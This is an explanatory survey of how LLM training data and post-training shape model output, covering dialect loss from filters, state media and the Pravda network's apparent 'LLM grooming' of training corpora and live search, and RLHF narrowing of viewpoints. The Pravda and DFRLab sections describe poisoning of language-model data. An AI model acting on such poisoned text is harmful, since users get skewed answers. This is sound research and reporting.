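When Google built C4, it discarded every page containing any word on a list of obscene and offensive terms. The list was originally meant to keep such words out of a search engine's autocomplete suggestions. Dodge and colleagues compared the corpus with and without this filter. The filter removed 30 million of 395 million pages, or about 8%, but 21% of the text, probably because a long page is more likely to contain a listed word.

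The researchers examined whose writing the list removed by using a statistical model of dialect, based on 60 million tweets and US census data, to assign each page to its most likely variety of English. The list removed 42% of pages in African American English (AAE), a rule-governed variety spoken by many Black Americans, and 32% of those in Hispanic-aligned English, compared with 6.2% of those in White-aligned English. The researchers also grouped 100,000 removed pages by subject. Only 31% fell into groups that were largely sexual, while other groups covered medicine, science, law and politics. Among the identity terms studied, words for sexual orientation, such as "gay" and "bisexual", were the most strongly associated with removal.

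These figures measure how much text the list removed, but not how much of it was harmless. Dodge and colleagues checked this by hand only in a sample of 50 removed pages that mentioned "lesbian" or "gay". They found that 22% of the "lesbian" pages and 36% of the "gay" pages were not offensive or not sexual. There is no such figure for AAE.

The list also wasn't the main reason C4 contained so little AAE. AAE made up 0.07% of the pages in the finished corpus, and the removal rates imply that it would have made up only about 0.11% without the list. Other filters may have removed AAE earlier, or the crawl may have contained little of it. The dialect model may also have missed some, since it was built for tweets.

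Developers also block whole websites. RefinedWeb's blocklist covered 4.6 million domains. *Towards a Cleaner Document-Oriented Multilingual Crawled Corpus* (2022) identified adult pages with a list that schools use to control internet access. The list includes several social networks because some of their users post adult material, so a developer who removes every listed site also loses the other users' posts.

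### Quality classifiers

A quality classifier scores a page by how closely it resembles text that the developer considers good. For GPT-3, OpenAI trained one to distinguish Wikipedia, books and pages popular on Reddit from random web pages. Those reference texts come from a narrow group of writers and readers. In 2016, for example, 71% of Reddit's users were male and 59% were aged 18 to 29.

Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022), in *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, rebuilt this classifier and ran it on 910,000 articles from 1,410 US high-school newspapers, which let them compare similar kinds of writing from different places. Articles from larger schools and from wealthier, better-educated and more urban areas scored higher, but each effect was small. A school's average score was about one percentage point higher where local home values were twice as high, or where the share of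 adults with degrees was 17 points higher. All the factors together explained only 14% of the variation between schools.

Subject matter had a much larger effect. Opinion pieces about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored 35 points higher than pieces about food. A high score did not indicate accuracy, because the classifier scored reliable and unreliable news sources about the same.

Lucy and colleagues also found large differences by subject. Discarding the tenth of all pages that scored lowest on a classifier modelled on GPT-3's removed 33% of those by home inspectors. Pages by people in less prestigious occupations tended to score slightly lower. But there was no significant link between a country's scores and its GDP, and most filters removed organisations' pages more often than individuals' pages. The two studies show that quality filters favour writing that resembles the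 reference texts, and that people in some places and occupations produce more of it. They don't show that the filters favour wealth everywhere.

### Whether newer pipelines do the same

Most of these methods remain in use. According to *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026), the recent open corpus *Dolma 3* uses website blocklists, a quality classifier and a rule that keeps only pages rated at least 65% likely to be English. The German model in *From Data to Device* (2026) uses filters similar to C4's, with translated keywords. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) warns that such pipelines still remove text in minority dialects and small languages, and notes that some developers now use language models to rate text quality. *The Common Pile v0.1* (2025) filters more lightly, with a quality threshold so low that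 its classifier removes only the noisiest web pages.

That corpus also excludes near-duplicates, because repeated text harms performance and makes models more likely to memorise it. Neither the C4 audit nor *AboutMe* measured which communities lose text this way. Removing copies should reduce the influence of anyone who publishes the same text many times. It could also shrink a small language's corpus considerably if much of the web text in that language is copies of the same scripture.

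In *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026) tested four filters on sentences from a 2024 crawl, including the C4 word list and a toxicity classifier from the first Dolma corpus. Among sentences that at least one filter had flagged, the C4 list flagged 76.8% of those mentioning transgender people and 48.5% of those mentioning cisgender people. The comparison left out sentences that no filter had flagged, so these percentages are not shares of all such sentences on the web. Results also varied by filter, with the C4 list flagging 99.3% of the sentences mentioning Central Americans and the Dolma classifier flagging 8.1%.

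### The case for filtering, and what a fairer filter would need

Developers have to filter training data because raw crawls contain spam, pornography, abuse and large amounts of boilerplate. Some of the abuse targets the same minorities whose writing the filters remove. Stranisci and colleagues cite earlier research showing that toxicity filtering makes models less likely to produce unsafe text but lowers their scores on other tests.

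Strict quality filtering is harder to defend as necessary for capable models. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) found that a reproduction of RefinedWeb's filters left only 13% of the data, and that pretraining was "surprisingly resilient" to low-quality text. These findings suggest that developers could keep more text with little loss of capability, though their models might be less safe. Current filters also miss much of what they are meant to catch. In the 2026 audit, 2,948 sentences passed all four filters even though a separate safety model classed them as toxic or demeaning.

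To avoid removing minority text, a filter would have to consider context, because the same word can be a slur or a term of solidarity depending on the speaker. Its developer would also have to measure errors separately for each group, to check that the filter removes harmless African American English no more often than other harmless English. Language detectors would need training on ordinary web text in small languages and non-standard varieties, and would have to handle pages in more than one language. Quality classifiers would need reference texts from a wider range of writers.

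All of this depends on people deciding which text is harmless, and they often disagree. Two linguistics students judged 500 sentences for Stranisci and colleagues and would have kept 88.5% of the ones the filters flagged. That figure is probably not typical, because the researchers deliberately chose many sentences on which the automated systems disagreed. The students agreed with each other only moderately. In their comments, they supported removing some advertisements for sex work as degrading and keeping others because sex workers might otherwise feel unrepresented. The researchers recommend consulting the affected groups and publishing how often each word list flags text about them.

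### Text written by models

Crawlers also collect machine-generated text. Even in 2019, Google Patents, which includes machine translations, supplied more text to C4 than any other website. Shumailov and colleagues (2024) found that when models train repeatedly on text that earlier models produced, rare forms can disappear. Zaghouani (2026), in *The Generator-Eraser Paradox*, applies this finding to dialects, whose rare forms are often the words and constructions that make them distinctive.

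When a model is trained on another model's output, rare words can disappear by chance alone. Suppose a dialect word accounts for one in every 10,000 words a model writes, and 10,000 words of its output become the next model's entire training set. The probability that the dialect word never appears in that set is (1 − 1/10,000)^10,000, or about 37%, in which case the next model can't learn it. Real training sets are far larger, but they also contain far rarer forms, which can be lost in the same way.

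The main reply is that developers keep using human text alongside the machine-written kind. A simple calculation shows how much this helps. Let p be a form's frequency in human text and h the share of human text in each new training set. Let c be how often a model uses the form, relative to its frequency in the model's training data. After many generations, the form's frequency in the training data settles at:

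frequency = hp / (1 − (1 − h)c)

If each model uses the form half as often as its training data did (c = 0.5) and there is no human text, the frequency halves every generation and falls to about 3% of p after five. If half of each training set is human text, the frequency settles at two-thirds of p. Mixing in human text therefore reduces the loss, but only for forms that remain in that text after filtering, and C4's word list had already removed 42% of the pages in AAE.

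## State media in the training data

Filters and blocked crawlers reduce what some communities contribute to a training set. A government that controls its press can contribute more, because it publishes large amounts of free text that other websites copy. Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *State media control influences large language models*, argue that this has already made models' answers more favourable to such governments. They present six linked studies, five on China and one comparing 37 countries. They acknowledge that each study's results have other possible explanations, and base their argument on how well the six fit together.

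The researchers use the term "state-coordinated media" for news text that a government scripts or curates, whether or not it appears in a state outlet. They avoid the word "propaganda" because people often use it to attack media they oppose. For China, they used two collections. One has 530,694 newspaper articles that earlier research traced to central government scripts, including articles in commercial newspapers. The other has 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping's political thought.

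### Copies in an open corpus

The researchers first looked for state text in CulturaX, an open multilingual corpus built from Common Crawl. They split each of its nearly 190 million Chinese documents into overlapping runs of five words and compared these with the runs in the state articles. If no run occurs twice in the same document, the similarity of documents A and B is:

similarity = shared runs / √(runs in A × runs in B)

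The researchers counted a score of 0.2 or more as a match. A 500-word article has 496 five-word runs and a 1,000-word web page has 996, so the two would need 141 runs in common to match, which one copied passage of 145 words would provide. Two research assistants checked a sample of pairs that scored between 0.2 and 0.3. One judged that 86% of them involved copying, and the other judged that 95% did.

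About 3.1 million documents matched, or 1.64% of the Chinese part of CulturaX. Pages about football or the weather matched at about the same rate. The rate was higher for all the political keywords, from 3.3% to 24% of the pages that named particular leaders or institutions. Only 12% of the matching documents came from a known government or news site, so most of the text reached the corpus through other websites.

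Waight and colleagues point out that 1.64% is about 41 times the share of documents from Chinese-language Wikipedia. That comparison exaggerates the difference, because it counts copies of state text anywhere on the web but counts Wikipedia's text only on Wikipedia's own site. When the researchers searched for copies of Wikipedia's text in the same way, they found 12 times as many matches for state-coordinated media as for Wikipedia.

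### Phrases that models have memorised

Commercial models may not have trained on data like CulturaX, but a model that can complete a long, distinctive phrase was probably trained on it. The researchers selected 20-word phrases, about 1,000 typical of state-coordinated media and about 1,000 typical of other Chinese web pages. They gave five OpenAI and Anthropic models the first ten words of each phrase and checked whether the models returned the rest nearly unchanged. The models completed between 3% and almost 10% of the state media phrases, at least as high a rate as for the other phrases.

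The researchers checked whether the models might simply have guessed well because official language is formulaic. They looked up how each opening continued in a sample of CulturaX. Only 6% of the state openings had a single continuation, compared with 44% of the ordinary ones, so the state phrases should have been harder to guess.

It is less clear why the models memorised the state phrases. Waight and colleagues suggest that these phrases are repeated more often, but in their sample the ordinary openings had a median of 3,469 occurrences, against 89 for the state phrases. CulturaX leaves out duplicate pages, so it may undercount repetition in the companies' own data. A memorised phrase is evidence that a model trained on the text, but not that the text changed the model's answers to political questions.

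### Adding state news to a model

To test for such a change, the researchers continued the pretraining of Llama 2 13b, a small model that anyone can download and whose original training data included very little Chinese. They trained one version on scripted articles, another on unscripted articles from the state-controlled press, matched to the scripted ones by topic, year and length, and a third on Chinese web pages that didn't match state-coordinated media. They then gave all the versions the same training, mostly in English, in answering questions. An LLM judge, GPT-4o, compared their answers to 144 questions about China with those of a version trained without the extra Chinese text.

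After training on only 6,400 examples of scripted news, the model gave the answer more favourable to China's government almost 80% of the time when the questions were in Chinese, compared with the roughly 50% expected if the extra text made no difference. The other two sets of text also made the answers more favourable, but by less. When asked whether China is an autocracy, the original model said it is. After 64,000 examples, the version trained on scripted news called China a democratic country, while the version trained on web pages still called it autocratic.

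This is the only one of the six studies in which the researchers changed the training data themselves, so it provides the most direct evidence of cause. But a peer reviewer objected that commercial models train on state news mixed with neutral and critical text, whereas this small model trained on almost nothing but state news. The state news also came late in training, when new examples probably have more influence. Waight and colleagues accept that the experiment shows a plausible mechanism but cannot show how large the effect is in commercial models. They got similar results with Llama 3.1. The effect shrank when they translated the question-answering examples into Chinese, which suggests that post-training can offset some of it.

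The scripted news most affected answers in Chinese. It also affected answers in Japanese and, to a lesser extent, Korean, which share some written characters with Chinese. The effect on English answers was smaller. If commercial models have learned from the same kind of text, their answers should be more favourable to China's government in Chinese than in English.

### The same question in two languages

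The researchers tested this prediction by putting the same questions to GPT-3.5 in both languages. They translated each answer into the other language so raters could compare a pair without knowing which answer was originally in Chinese. Nine research assistants who knew Chinese politics chose the more favourable answer in each pair. They chose the answer to the Chinese prompt 75.3% of the time for questions about China and 52.8% of the time, close to chance, for questions about other countries.

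A larger test with LLM judges found the same difference in four models. The answer to the Chinese prompt was more favourable to China in 68.8% of pairs for Claude Sonnet, 72.6% for GPT-3.5, 84.0% for GPT-4o and 88.2% for Claude Opus. Several models were also more favourable to Russia and North Korea when prompted in Chinese, but there was no clear pattern for the United States or Britain.

The researchers also tested questions from real users. They took 822 prompts that mentioned Xi or the Chinese Communist Party from WildChat, a collection of conversations that users had agreed to share, and 130 questions from two Chinese question-and-answer sites. All four models were again more favourable when the prompt was in Chinese.

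In a sample of 98 Chinese-language WildChat conversations about Chinese politics, 47% of the users wanted the model to write something, such as a school essay, and 30% wanted an answer to a question. The slant can therefore affect what people write as well as what they read. But WildChat's users were volunteers and may not be typical.

### Thirty-seven countries

If state control of the media causes the difference, the same difference should appear in other countries without a free press. The researchers chose 37 countries, each home to at least 70% of the speakers of its national language, so that one government could greatly influence text in that language. They put about 134 questions per country to four models, in English and in the national language, and compared the results with Reporters Without Borders' press freedom index.

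For countries with little press freedom, answers in the national language tended to be more favourable to the country and its institutions than answers in English. For the freest countries, answers in the national language were about as favourable as those in English, or slightly less so. The pattern was much weaker for questions about individual leaders, especially with the Claude models, whose answers often include no judgement of political figures.

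Waight and colleagues call this result correlational because they could not vary press freedom themselves. Turkmenistan and Norway, for example, also differ in wealth, political culture and the amount of online text in their languages. Any of these differences could affect a model's answers.

### Rival explanations

The link with press freedom is unlikely to arise just because people who write in some languages are more positive about politics. When the researchers asked about the United States and China in the same national languages, the link mostly disappeared, although answers in the languages of less free countries somewhat favoured China.

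National pride is harder to rule out, because it would affect only what people write about their own country. The Llama experiment suggests that ordinary Chinese writing accounts for part of the effect, since unmatched web pages also made the answers more favourable. Scripted news had a larger effect than unscripted news on similar topics, which national pride alone doesn't easily explain. But the researchers could not completely separate culture from state control, because people also write ordinary web pages under censorship, and some of their apparent support for the government may be caution.

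Translation could also distort the comparison, for example by making an answer sound warmer. In the language tests, the LLM judges saw every pair once in each language, so each answer appeared in translation once, and a distortion that affected both directions equally would cancel out. For the 37-country study, the researchers excluded languages that GPT-4o translated poorly. Even so, the Claude results were somewhat weaker when the judge read both answers in the national language. English might be an unfair point of comparison, so the researchers tried Spanish and Chinese instead. The pattern held except for Claude Sonnet when Chinese was the point of comparison.

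The researchers checked the LLM judges for bias by using a sample of human ratings to correct the judges' verdicts on the Chinese and English answers, and the results barely changed. In the 37-country study, replacing Claude Opus with GPT-4o as the judge of Claude's answers also made little difference, though the two models may share a bias.

Post-training may also contribute to the gap between languages. If developers do most of it in English, it may make English answers more critical of authoritarian governments while leaving answers in other languages closer to the pretraining text. The smaller effect after Chinese question-answering training is consistent with this. In that case, state media would still explain why the Chinese answers are favourable, but post-training would explain part of the gap.

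A smaller test suggests that the mechanism extends beyond propaganda. The researchers asked models, in many languages, when children should receive particular vaccine doses, and looked at doses for which a country's official timing differed from that of the United States. GPT-4o gave the official national timing an estimated 8% of the time when 60% of a language's speakers lived in the country, and about 17% of the time when 98% did. An institution thus seems to have more influence when it dominates what people write in a language. Still, the models gave the American timing most often, regardless of the language.

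### Newer models

The original tests used models from 2023 and 2024. Solomon Messing, one of the paper's co-authors, reports that the team repeated the main studies on current models in 2026. The correlation between a country's press freedom and how much more favourable the models were in its language than in English was −0.89. This is very strong, since −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship. But the correlation measures how consistently the two go together, not how large the slant is or what causes the relationship.

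Every current model in the test was more favourable to Chinese leaders and institutions in Chinese than in English. DeepSeek V4 Pro, whose Chinese developer is also subject to state rules, was the most favourable of nine models in both languages. Newer models also completed far more of the memorised phrases, but they completed far more ordinary web phrases too, so this doesn't show that state media make up a larger share of their training data.

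Developers could hide the language gap by having the model translate every question into English before answering. Waight and colleagues warn that the state text would still influence the model, but comparing its answers across languages would no longer reveal that influence.

### Text written for models to find

Waight and colleagues think the influence of state media on models has so far been unintentional. The Pravda network, by contrast, appears to target AI systems. Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) reports that the network consists of about 150 websites that republish material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers. These sites published more than 3.6 million articles in 2024. The American Sunlight Project, a US non-profit, warned in February 2025 that the network seemed designed to influence chatbots more than human readers, and called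 this "LLM grooming".

Such text can reach a chatbot's users in two ways. A developer may train a model on it, in which case it can affect answers without any visible source. The chatbot may also find it in a live web search and use it in an answer, often with a link. Press reports did not always distinguish between the two. The headline of Meduza's *Russian disinformation network flooded training data to manipulate Western AI chatbots* (2025) refers to training, whereas Gizmodo's *Russia is grooming global AI models to cite propaganda sources* connects the tactic with live search.

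Both articles describe an audit by NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation. According to the AI Incident Database, NewsGuard tested ten chatbots on 15 false stories that the network had spread. Gizmodo reports that the chatbots repeated the false story in 33.55% of answers, debunked it in 48.22% and gave no real answer in 18.22%. Seven of the ten cited Pravda articles as sources.

Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, found much less repetition of false claims. In April 2025, they collected 416 answers by putting 13 prompts to four chatbots from two locations, repeating each prompt four times. They found that 5% of the answers supported a false claim and 8% cited a Pravda site. They criticise NewsGuard for not publishing its full set of prompts, for using obscure prompts meant to evade safety filters, and for counting some answers as repetition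 even though the chatbot had identified the claim as disinformation.

Alyukov and colleagues attribute the citations to data voids, topics that reliable sources barely cover. All 34 citations came in answers to narrow questions that closely matched Pravda stories. The 96 answers to the three prompts about widely debunked claims contained none. The researchers argue that successful grooming would have produced citations across all kinds of prompts. They also note that the Pravda network translates pro-Kremlin material in bulk, whether or not Western media have covered the topic, which suggests that it isn't deliberately looking for voids.

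This evidence counts against the idea that Pravda has broadly corrupted chatbots' answers, but it is weaker evidence that the flood of articles had no effect. A flood would be most likely to work on topics with few other sources, so a concentration of citations on obscure topics does not show whether the flood worked. A network can also fill a data void without having looked for one. Voids may grow if independent publishers charge for access or block crawlers while state outlets remain free.

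The difference between 33% and 5% doesn't settle the dispute either, because the two audits used different prompts, chatbots and scoring rules. The smaller study also found problems that its 5% figure doesn't include. Of the 30 answers that cited Pravda without supporting the false claim, about a third presented its articles as one side of "conflicting reports", and only one explicitly identified the site as a source of disinformation.

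### Evidence for the training route

A chatbot's citations show what it found in a live search, not what the model learned in training. *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), from the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab, searched Common Crawl for the Pravda network instead. The archive contained 37 English-language Pravda articles in November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later. The network's sites give crawlers a directory of their pages, which makes the pages easy to copy.

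DFRLab concludes that this will almost certainly skew future models on topics that matter to Russian foreign policy, but the evidence does not yet support that much confidence. Forty thousand pages are only about 0.002% of the pages in a single monthly crawl, although the share could be much higher on obscure topics. Developers may also filter the pages out before training. DFRLab cites an experiment in which 250 malicious documents were enough to compromise a model, but republished news stories may not have the same effect as documents written for an attack.

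DFRLab could not test whether Llama 3.1 405B, a large open model, had memorised Pravda articles, because most of them were published after the model's knowledge cutoff of December 2023. It tested older material instead. When it entered the opening of a January 2023 article from the Russian state outlet RT about supposed US biological laboratories in Ukraine, the model reproduced the rest almost word for word. Common Crawl had archived that article at least 17 times in 2023.

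DFRLab found less trace of other operations in the model's output. It could not get the model to reproduce any articles from a Russian site called Reliable Russian News, even though Common Crawl had archived nearly 10,000 of the site's pages. Developers may have filtered them out, or the model may have trained on them without memorising them. Many pages from Glassbridge, a network of Chinese public-relations firms, load their text with a script that Common Crawl doesn't run, so the archived copies are empty. Glassbridge's press releases don't load this way, and the model reproduced one from a Chinese state broadcaster almost exactly.

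The two routes need different remedies. Developers can immediately exclude a known site from live search, but new sites may be hard to identify. Gazzetta's *The engine behind the answer* examined the sources that models cited in Persian answers about Iran and could not classify 7.3% of the citations. Most of those led to anonymous, recently registered websites.

DFRLab argues that developers should filter out unwanted text before training, because only expensive retraining can remove it afterward. Blocking known websites would catch much of the Pravda network but far less of China's state-coordinated media, because most of the CulturaX documents that matched this media came from other kinds of sites.

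## Preference training and the narrowing of viewpoints

A base model has learned from many kinds of writers and can continue a text in the style of most of them. Post-training turns it into an assistant with one recognisable manner and, often, one usual answer to a question on which people disagree. How far preference training contributes to this narrowing depends on who judges the model's answers and how strongly the training favours the answers they prefer.

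### From judgments to a trained model

Developers usually start with supervised fine-tuning, in which the base model trains on example prompts and good answers until it follows instructions. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual next steps. The model writes two answers to the same prompt, such as a request to suggest a drink, and a judge picks the better one. The developer collects many thousands of these choices and trains a reward model to predict them. The main model then answers new prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and the training program adjusts the main model to make high-scoring answers more likely. A common variant, direct preference optimisation, trains the main model directly on the judges' choices, without a reward model.

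The judges may be contractors, crowdworkers or another language model. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) say in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* that developers often give judges a narrow definition of a good answer. The researchers gave the judges for their own dataset no definition. OpenAI and Anthropic also publish written rules for their models' behaviour, which a later section covers.

Most reward models rest on the Bradley-Terry model, which links scores to choices. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two answers, the probability that a judge prefers A is:

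P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / [exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))]

Only the gap between the scores matters. If the main model simply chased the highest score, it would exploit the reward model's mistakes, so developers subtract a penalty for departing from the model they started with. The number β sets the size of the penalty. The model that achieves the best balance between score and penalty follows this rule:

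new probability ∝ old probability × exp(reward / β)

The symbol ∝ means "proportional to", since the new probabilities must still add up to 100%.

### How 60% becomes 98%

Suppose a prompt has two possible answers, the starting model gives each half the time, and 60% of judges prefer A. The Bradley-Terry model then puts the gap between the scores at ln(0.6/0.4) = ln 1.5, or about 0.41. The starting probabilities are equal, so they cancel out, and the trained model's odds of giving A are 1.5^(1/β) to 1. With β at 1, the odds are 1.5 to 1 and the model gives A 60% of the time, matching the judges. With β at 0.1, the odds are 1.5^10, or about 58 to 1, and the model gives A about 98% of the time.

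| Judges who prefer A | Model gives A (β = 1) | Model gives A (β = 0.5) | Model gives A (β = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 51% | 52% | 60% |
| 60% | 60% | 69% | 98% |
| 75% | 75% | 90% | over 99.9% |

In the 60% case, 40% of judges preferred B, but with a weak penalty the model almost never gives B. This can happen even if no judge thought B was a bad answer. Xiao and colleagues point out that with no penalty, the model would always give the majority's answer, even if the majority were only 51%.

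A strong penalty also has a drawback, because it preserves any imbalance in the starting model. Xiao and colleagues show that the trained model matches the judges' preferences only if β is 1 and the starting model is evenly split. If the starting model gives A only 20% of the time and β is 1, the trained model gives A 27% of the time, although most judges prefer it. Views that are both rare in the training text and unpopular with the judges fare worst. If the starting model expresses a view 20% of the time and 40% of judges prefer it, the trained model expresses it 14% of the time with β at 1 and 0.4% of the time with β at 0.1.

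Developers can sharpen the output again when the model writes. A setting called temperature raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results. At a temperature of 0.5, a 60/40 split becomes 69/31, and near zero the model always gives the more likely answer. In principle a high temperature reverses the sharpening from training, but undoing a β of 0.1 in this example would take a temperature of 10. Real models apply the setting to one word at a time, and their text becomes incoherent at much lower temperatures. Research cited in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) found that temperature cannot recover the variety lost in training.

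### Where real training departs from the formula

The formula describes the end point of perfect training, but developers usually stop earlier. This preserves more of the original variety, though Xiao and colleagues note that the training still moves the model toward the same biased target.

Real prompts also have a vast number of possible answers, and the starting model is almost never evenly split between two of them. When Xiao and colleagues drew pairs of answers from a small Llama 2 model, the model usually gave one answer nearly all of the pair's combined probability. They suspect that length is partly responsible, since every extra word lowers the probability of the whole text. A view can be less affected by this than any single text, because many texts express it.

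The reward model adds further distortion. Xiao and colleagues cite disagreement rates of 23% and 37% in two early projects with trained judges, but the reward model reduces every disagreement to a gap between two numbers. It would give the same scores for a 60/40 split whether most judges had no strong feelings or two groups with different values each voted as a bloc, though either might be the cause. Jiang and colleagues found that the six reward models they tested, like LLM judges, matched human ratings markedly less well on answers that divided the raters. The same was true of answers that people rated about equally good. If a reward model gives unequal scores to two answers that people like equally, training will favour one of them for no good reason.

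A bias in the reward model does not always reach the main model, however. In *Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation*, Ryan, Held and Yang (2024) used the reward model behind Starling, an open chatbot, to score the names of 181 countries as answers to 554 questions from Reddit, such as which country has the best flag. On average, the reward model scored 99.4% of the other countries below the United States, and its ranking correlated strongly (0.93) with US adults' opinions of countries in a 2017 Gallup poll. But Starling's ranking resembled its base model's, not the reward model's. Ryan and colleagues infer that preference training has little effect on topics that its prompts don't cover.

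### Judges' taste for the familiar

Preference training could narrow a model's output even if the judges had no political or cultural leanings. *Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) argues that people prefer text that is easy to process and similar to what they have read before. The researchers looked for this preference in HelpSteer, an open dataset in which raters scored answers separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. They took 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with equal correctness scores, and used two base models to calculate how predictable each answer was. Raters tended to rate the more predictable answer as more helpful. The strength of this preference (α) was 0.57 using one base model and 0.65 using the other, where zero would mean no preference.

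Equal correctness does not make two answers equally good. Predictable text may also be clearer, in which case the raters were partly rewarding clarity. Whatever its source, the preference compounds with the training formula. Among answers of equal merit, the rule becomes:

new probability ∝ (old probability)^(1 + α/β)

This has the same effect as lowering the temperature. Suppose the starting model gives two equally good answers 60% and 40% of the time. With α at 0.57 and β at 0.1, the exponent is 6.7, and the more familiar answer now appears about 94% of the time. This is only an illustration, because the researchers estimated α from average probabilities per word, not from the probabilities of whole answers. But it shows how judges could push out an unusual view or phrasing without disliking it. Minority dialects are also less predictable to a base model that has seen little of them, which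 may be one reason some reward models give lower scores to African American English, a problem discussed in the next section.

### What happens to models in training

Ryan and colleagues provided early evidence by comparing nine small open models from before and after post-training. They used 245 questions from GlobalOpinionQA that people in seven countries had answered. Post-training moved every model's answers closer to US opinion relative to opinion in Jordan, China and Nigeria, but made no clear difference relative to Germany, Australia or Brazil. Llama 2, for example, started 2.5 percentage points closer to Nigerian opinion than to American opinion and ended 3.5 points closer to American opinion. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that base models' answers to multiple-choice questions are close to random, so some of this shift may not reflect a change of opinion.

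The same study tested how well the models could guess the secret word from transcripts of a word game played by American, Indian and Nigerian speakers of English. Before post-training, the models did about equally badly on all three varieties of English. Post-training improved their results on all three, but widened the gap between varieties from about 1 point to as much as 17.1. Most of the gap appeared during supervised fine-tuning, and preference training added little. Post-training also improved reading comprehension in most of the nine languages tested, even though the developers were aiming for English. One fine-tuning dataset was accidentally 13.1% non-English.

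Comparing finished models can't isolate the cause, because developers change many things at once. Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, therefore ran the training themselves. They used everyday dilemmas with two reasonable options, one for each end of a cultural scale, such as individualism and collectivism. For each of six scales, they trained some versions of GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 4 to favour one end and other versions to favour the opposite end.

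With supervised fine-tuning, the models soon chose the trained side on nearly all new questions, including those about work and family, two subjects the researchers had left out of the training. This result may differ from Starling's because Dierking and colleagues trained directly on the value they were testing, while Starling's training probably included few questions about the merits of countries.

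The models also became worse at taking the other side when told to. At first they could answer from either end of the scale. By the end of training, Llama could do so on almost none of the questions, and it could no longer identify which option expressed the opposing view. Preference training had similar effects, which were stronger when the penalty for departing from the starting model was weaker, as the formula predicts.

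The loss was reversible. After the researchers briefly trained the Llama models to identify which option matched which view, both abilities rose above 90%, and the models mostly kept their trained default. The identification prompts closely resembled the instructions to take a side, so the models may partly have learned the format. The experiment is also harsher than normal post-training, which mixes many aims and seldom pushes one value so consistently. In free writing, the models' ability to argue the other side lasted longer, but it eventually declined too.

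Other research suggests that narrowing is common but not inevitable. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) found that models' answers can also be more varied than the human answers they are meant to match, and that supervised fine-tuning can correct too little variety as well as too much. Some of a base model's variety is nonsense, and *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* cites a study in which preference-trained models had more variety than others once the researchers counted only high-quality answers.

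It is harder to say how much preference training contributes to the similarity between models from different companies. Jiang and colleagues found that the 50 most similar answers to each prompt came from about eight different models on average. When asked to describe a range of phone cases, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both produced the phrase "Elevate your iPhone with our". A user who wants a different answer may therefore gain little by switching to another company's chatbot. But Jiang and colleagues did not test the cause, and they list pretraining data, contamination and post-training as possible explanations.

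### Who judges, and what they can choose

Developers have published little about the people who judge their models' responses. OpenAI reported that the judges for InstructGPT, an early preference-trained model, were mostly English speakers from the United States and Southeast Asia. Ryan and colleagues found that most datasets of human preferences since then gave no such details. Three of the four chatbots they studied were trained on GPT-4's judgments instead of people's, which passes GPT-4's preferences on to other models.

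Kirk and colleagues built PRISM to find out how much it matters who rates a model's answers. They recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries, who held 8,011 conversations with 21 models and rated the answers from 1 to 100. Each rating is linked to a profile of the person who gave it. The models' ranking changed depending on who rated them. Mistral's 7b model, for example, ranked seven places higher among participants from Africa than overall.

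The researchers then simulated letting a small group choose one model for everyone. Groups of 10 or 20 people were more likely to make a poor choice than groups of 100. When only men chose, women and non-binary people tended to be less satisfied with the result. When 100 white Americans chose, the US population as a whole was slightly happier than when a representative group of 100 did, but non-white people were less happy. No model suited everyone, and even the most popular of the four had only a 45% chance of being an American participant's favourite, compared with 25% by chance.

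PRISM's participants were English-speaking crowdworkers, and the sample still leans white, Western and educated. A more basic problem is that judges can only choose between the answers they see. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli et al., 2025) gives the example of someone who tells a chatbot they are struggling with a loss. Some people would want an answer that draws on their faith, and others a secular one. If the model only ever writes secular answers, even a perfectly representative panel of judges can't teach it that many people want answers that draw on faith.

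To measure the problem, the researchers surveyed 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Participants chose between answers to everyday prompts that expressed different values, such as traditional and secular ones. The researchers then gave 21 models the same prompts. In English, nearly all of the models' answers leaned towards secular values and self-expression, and only 41% of participants had preferences within the range that the models covered. That figure excludes cases where participants chose a standard Llama answer over the specially written ones, so it may understate how many people are content with what models already write.

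When a model wrote four answers to a prompt independently, at least one expressed traditional values 15% of the time. When the researchers asked in a single request for four answers "that represent diverse values", the figure rose to 60%. To test the effect on training, they had an LLM judge pick the answer that best fitted a given value. Models trained on its picks from PRISM's original answers, which came from 21 models, barely moved towards that value. When the picks came from a single model's deliberately varied answers, the same judge preferred the fine-tuned versions to the original about 70–90% of the time.

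The researchers used this method to collect Community Alignment, a much larger dataset of human preferences. The table compares it with PRISM and HH, a dataset Anthropic released in 2022.

| Dataset | Comparisons | Judges | Share not in English |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH | 169,352 | 115 | 0% |
| PRISM | 27,172 | 1,500 | 1% |
| Community Alignment | 233,319 | 3,603 | 66% |

At least ten people judged responses to each of 2,582 prompts in the Community Alignment dataset, so developers can see how opinion divides on a prompt instead of relying on one person's choice. The dataset covers only five countries, and a developer who averages all the judgments into one reward model will lose the information about how people disagreed.

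### Asking for variety

Users can recover some variety without retraining the model. Zhang, Yu and colleagues propose asking it for several answers at once, such as five jokes about coffee, along with the probability of each. In creative writing, this produced answers 1.6 to 2.1 times as varied as those produced by asking for one at a time, and recovered about two-thirds of the base model's variety. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that the method did about as well as asking for many answers without their probabilities, and sometimes worse, so the probabilities may not be the important part.

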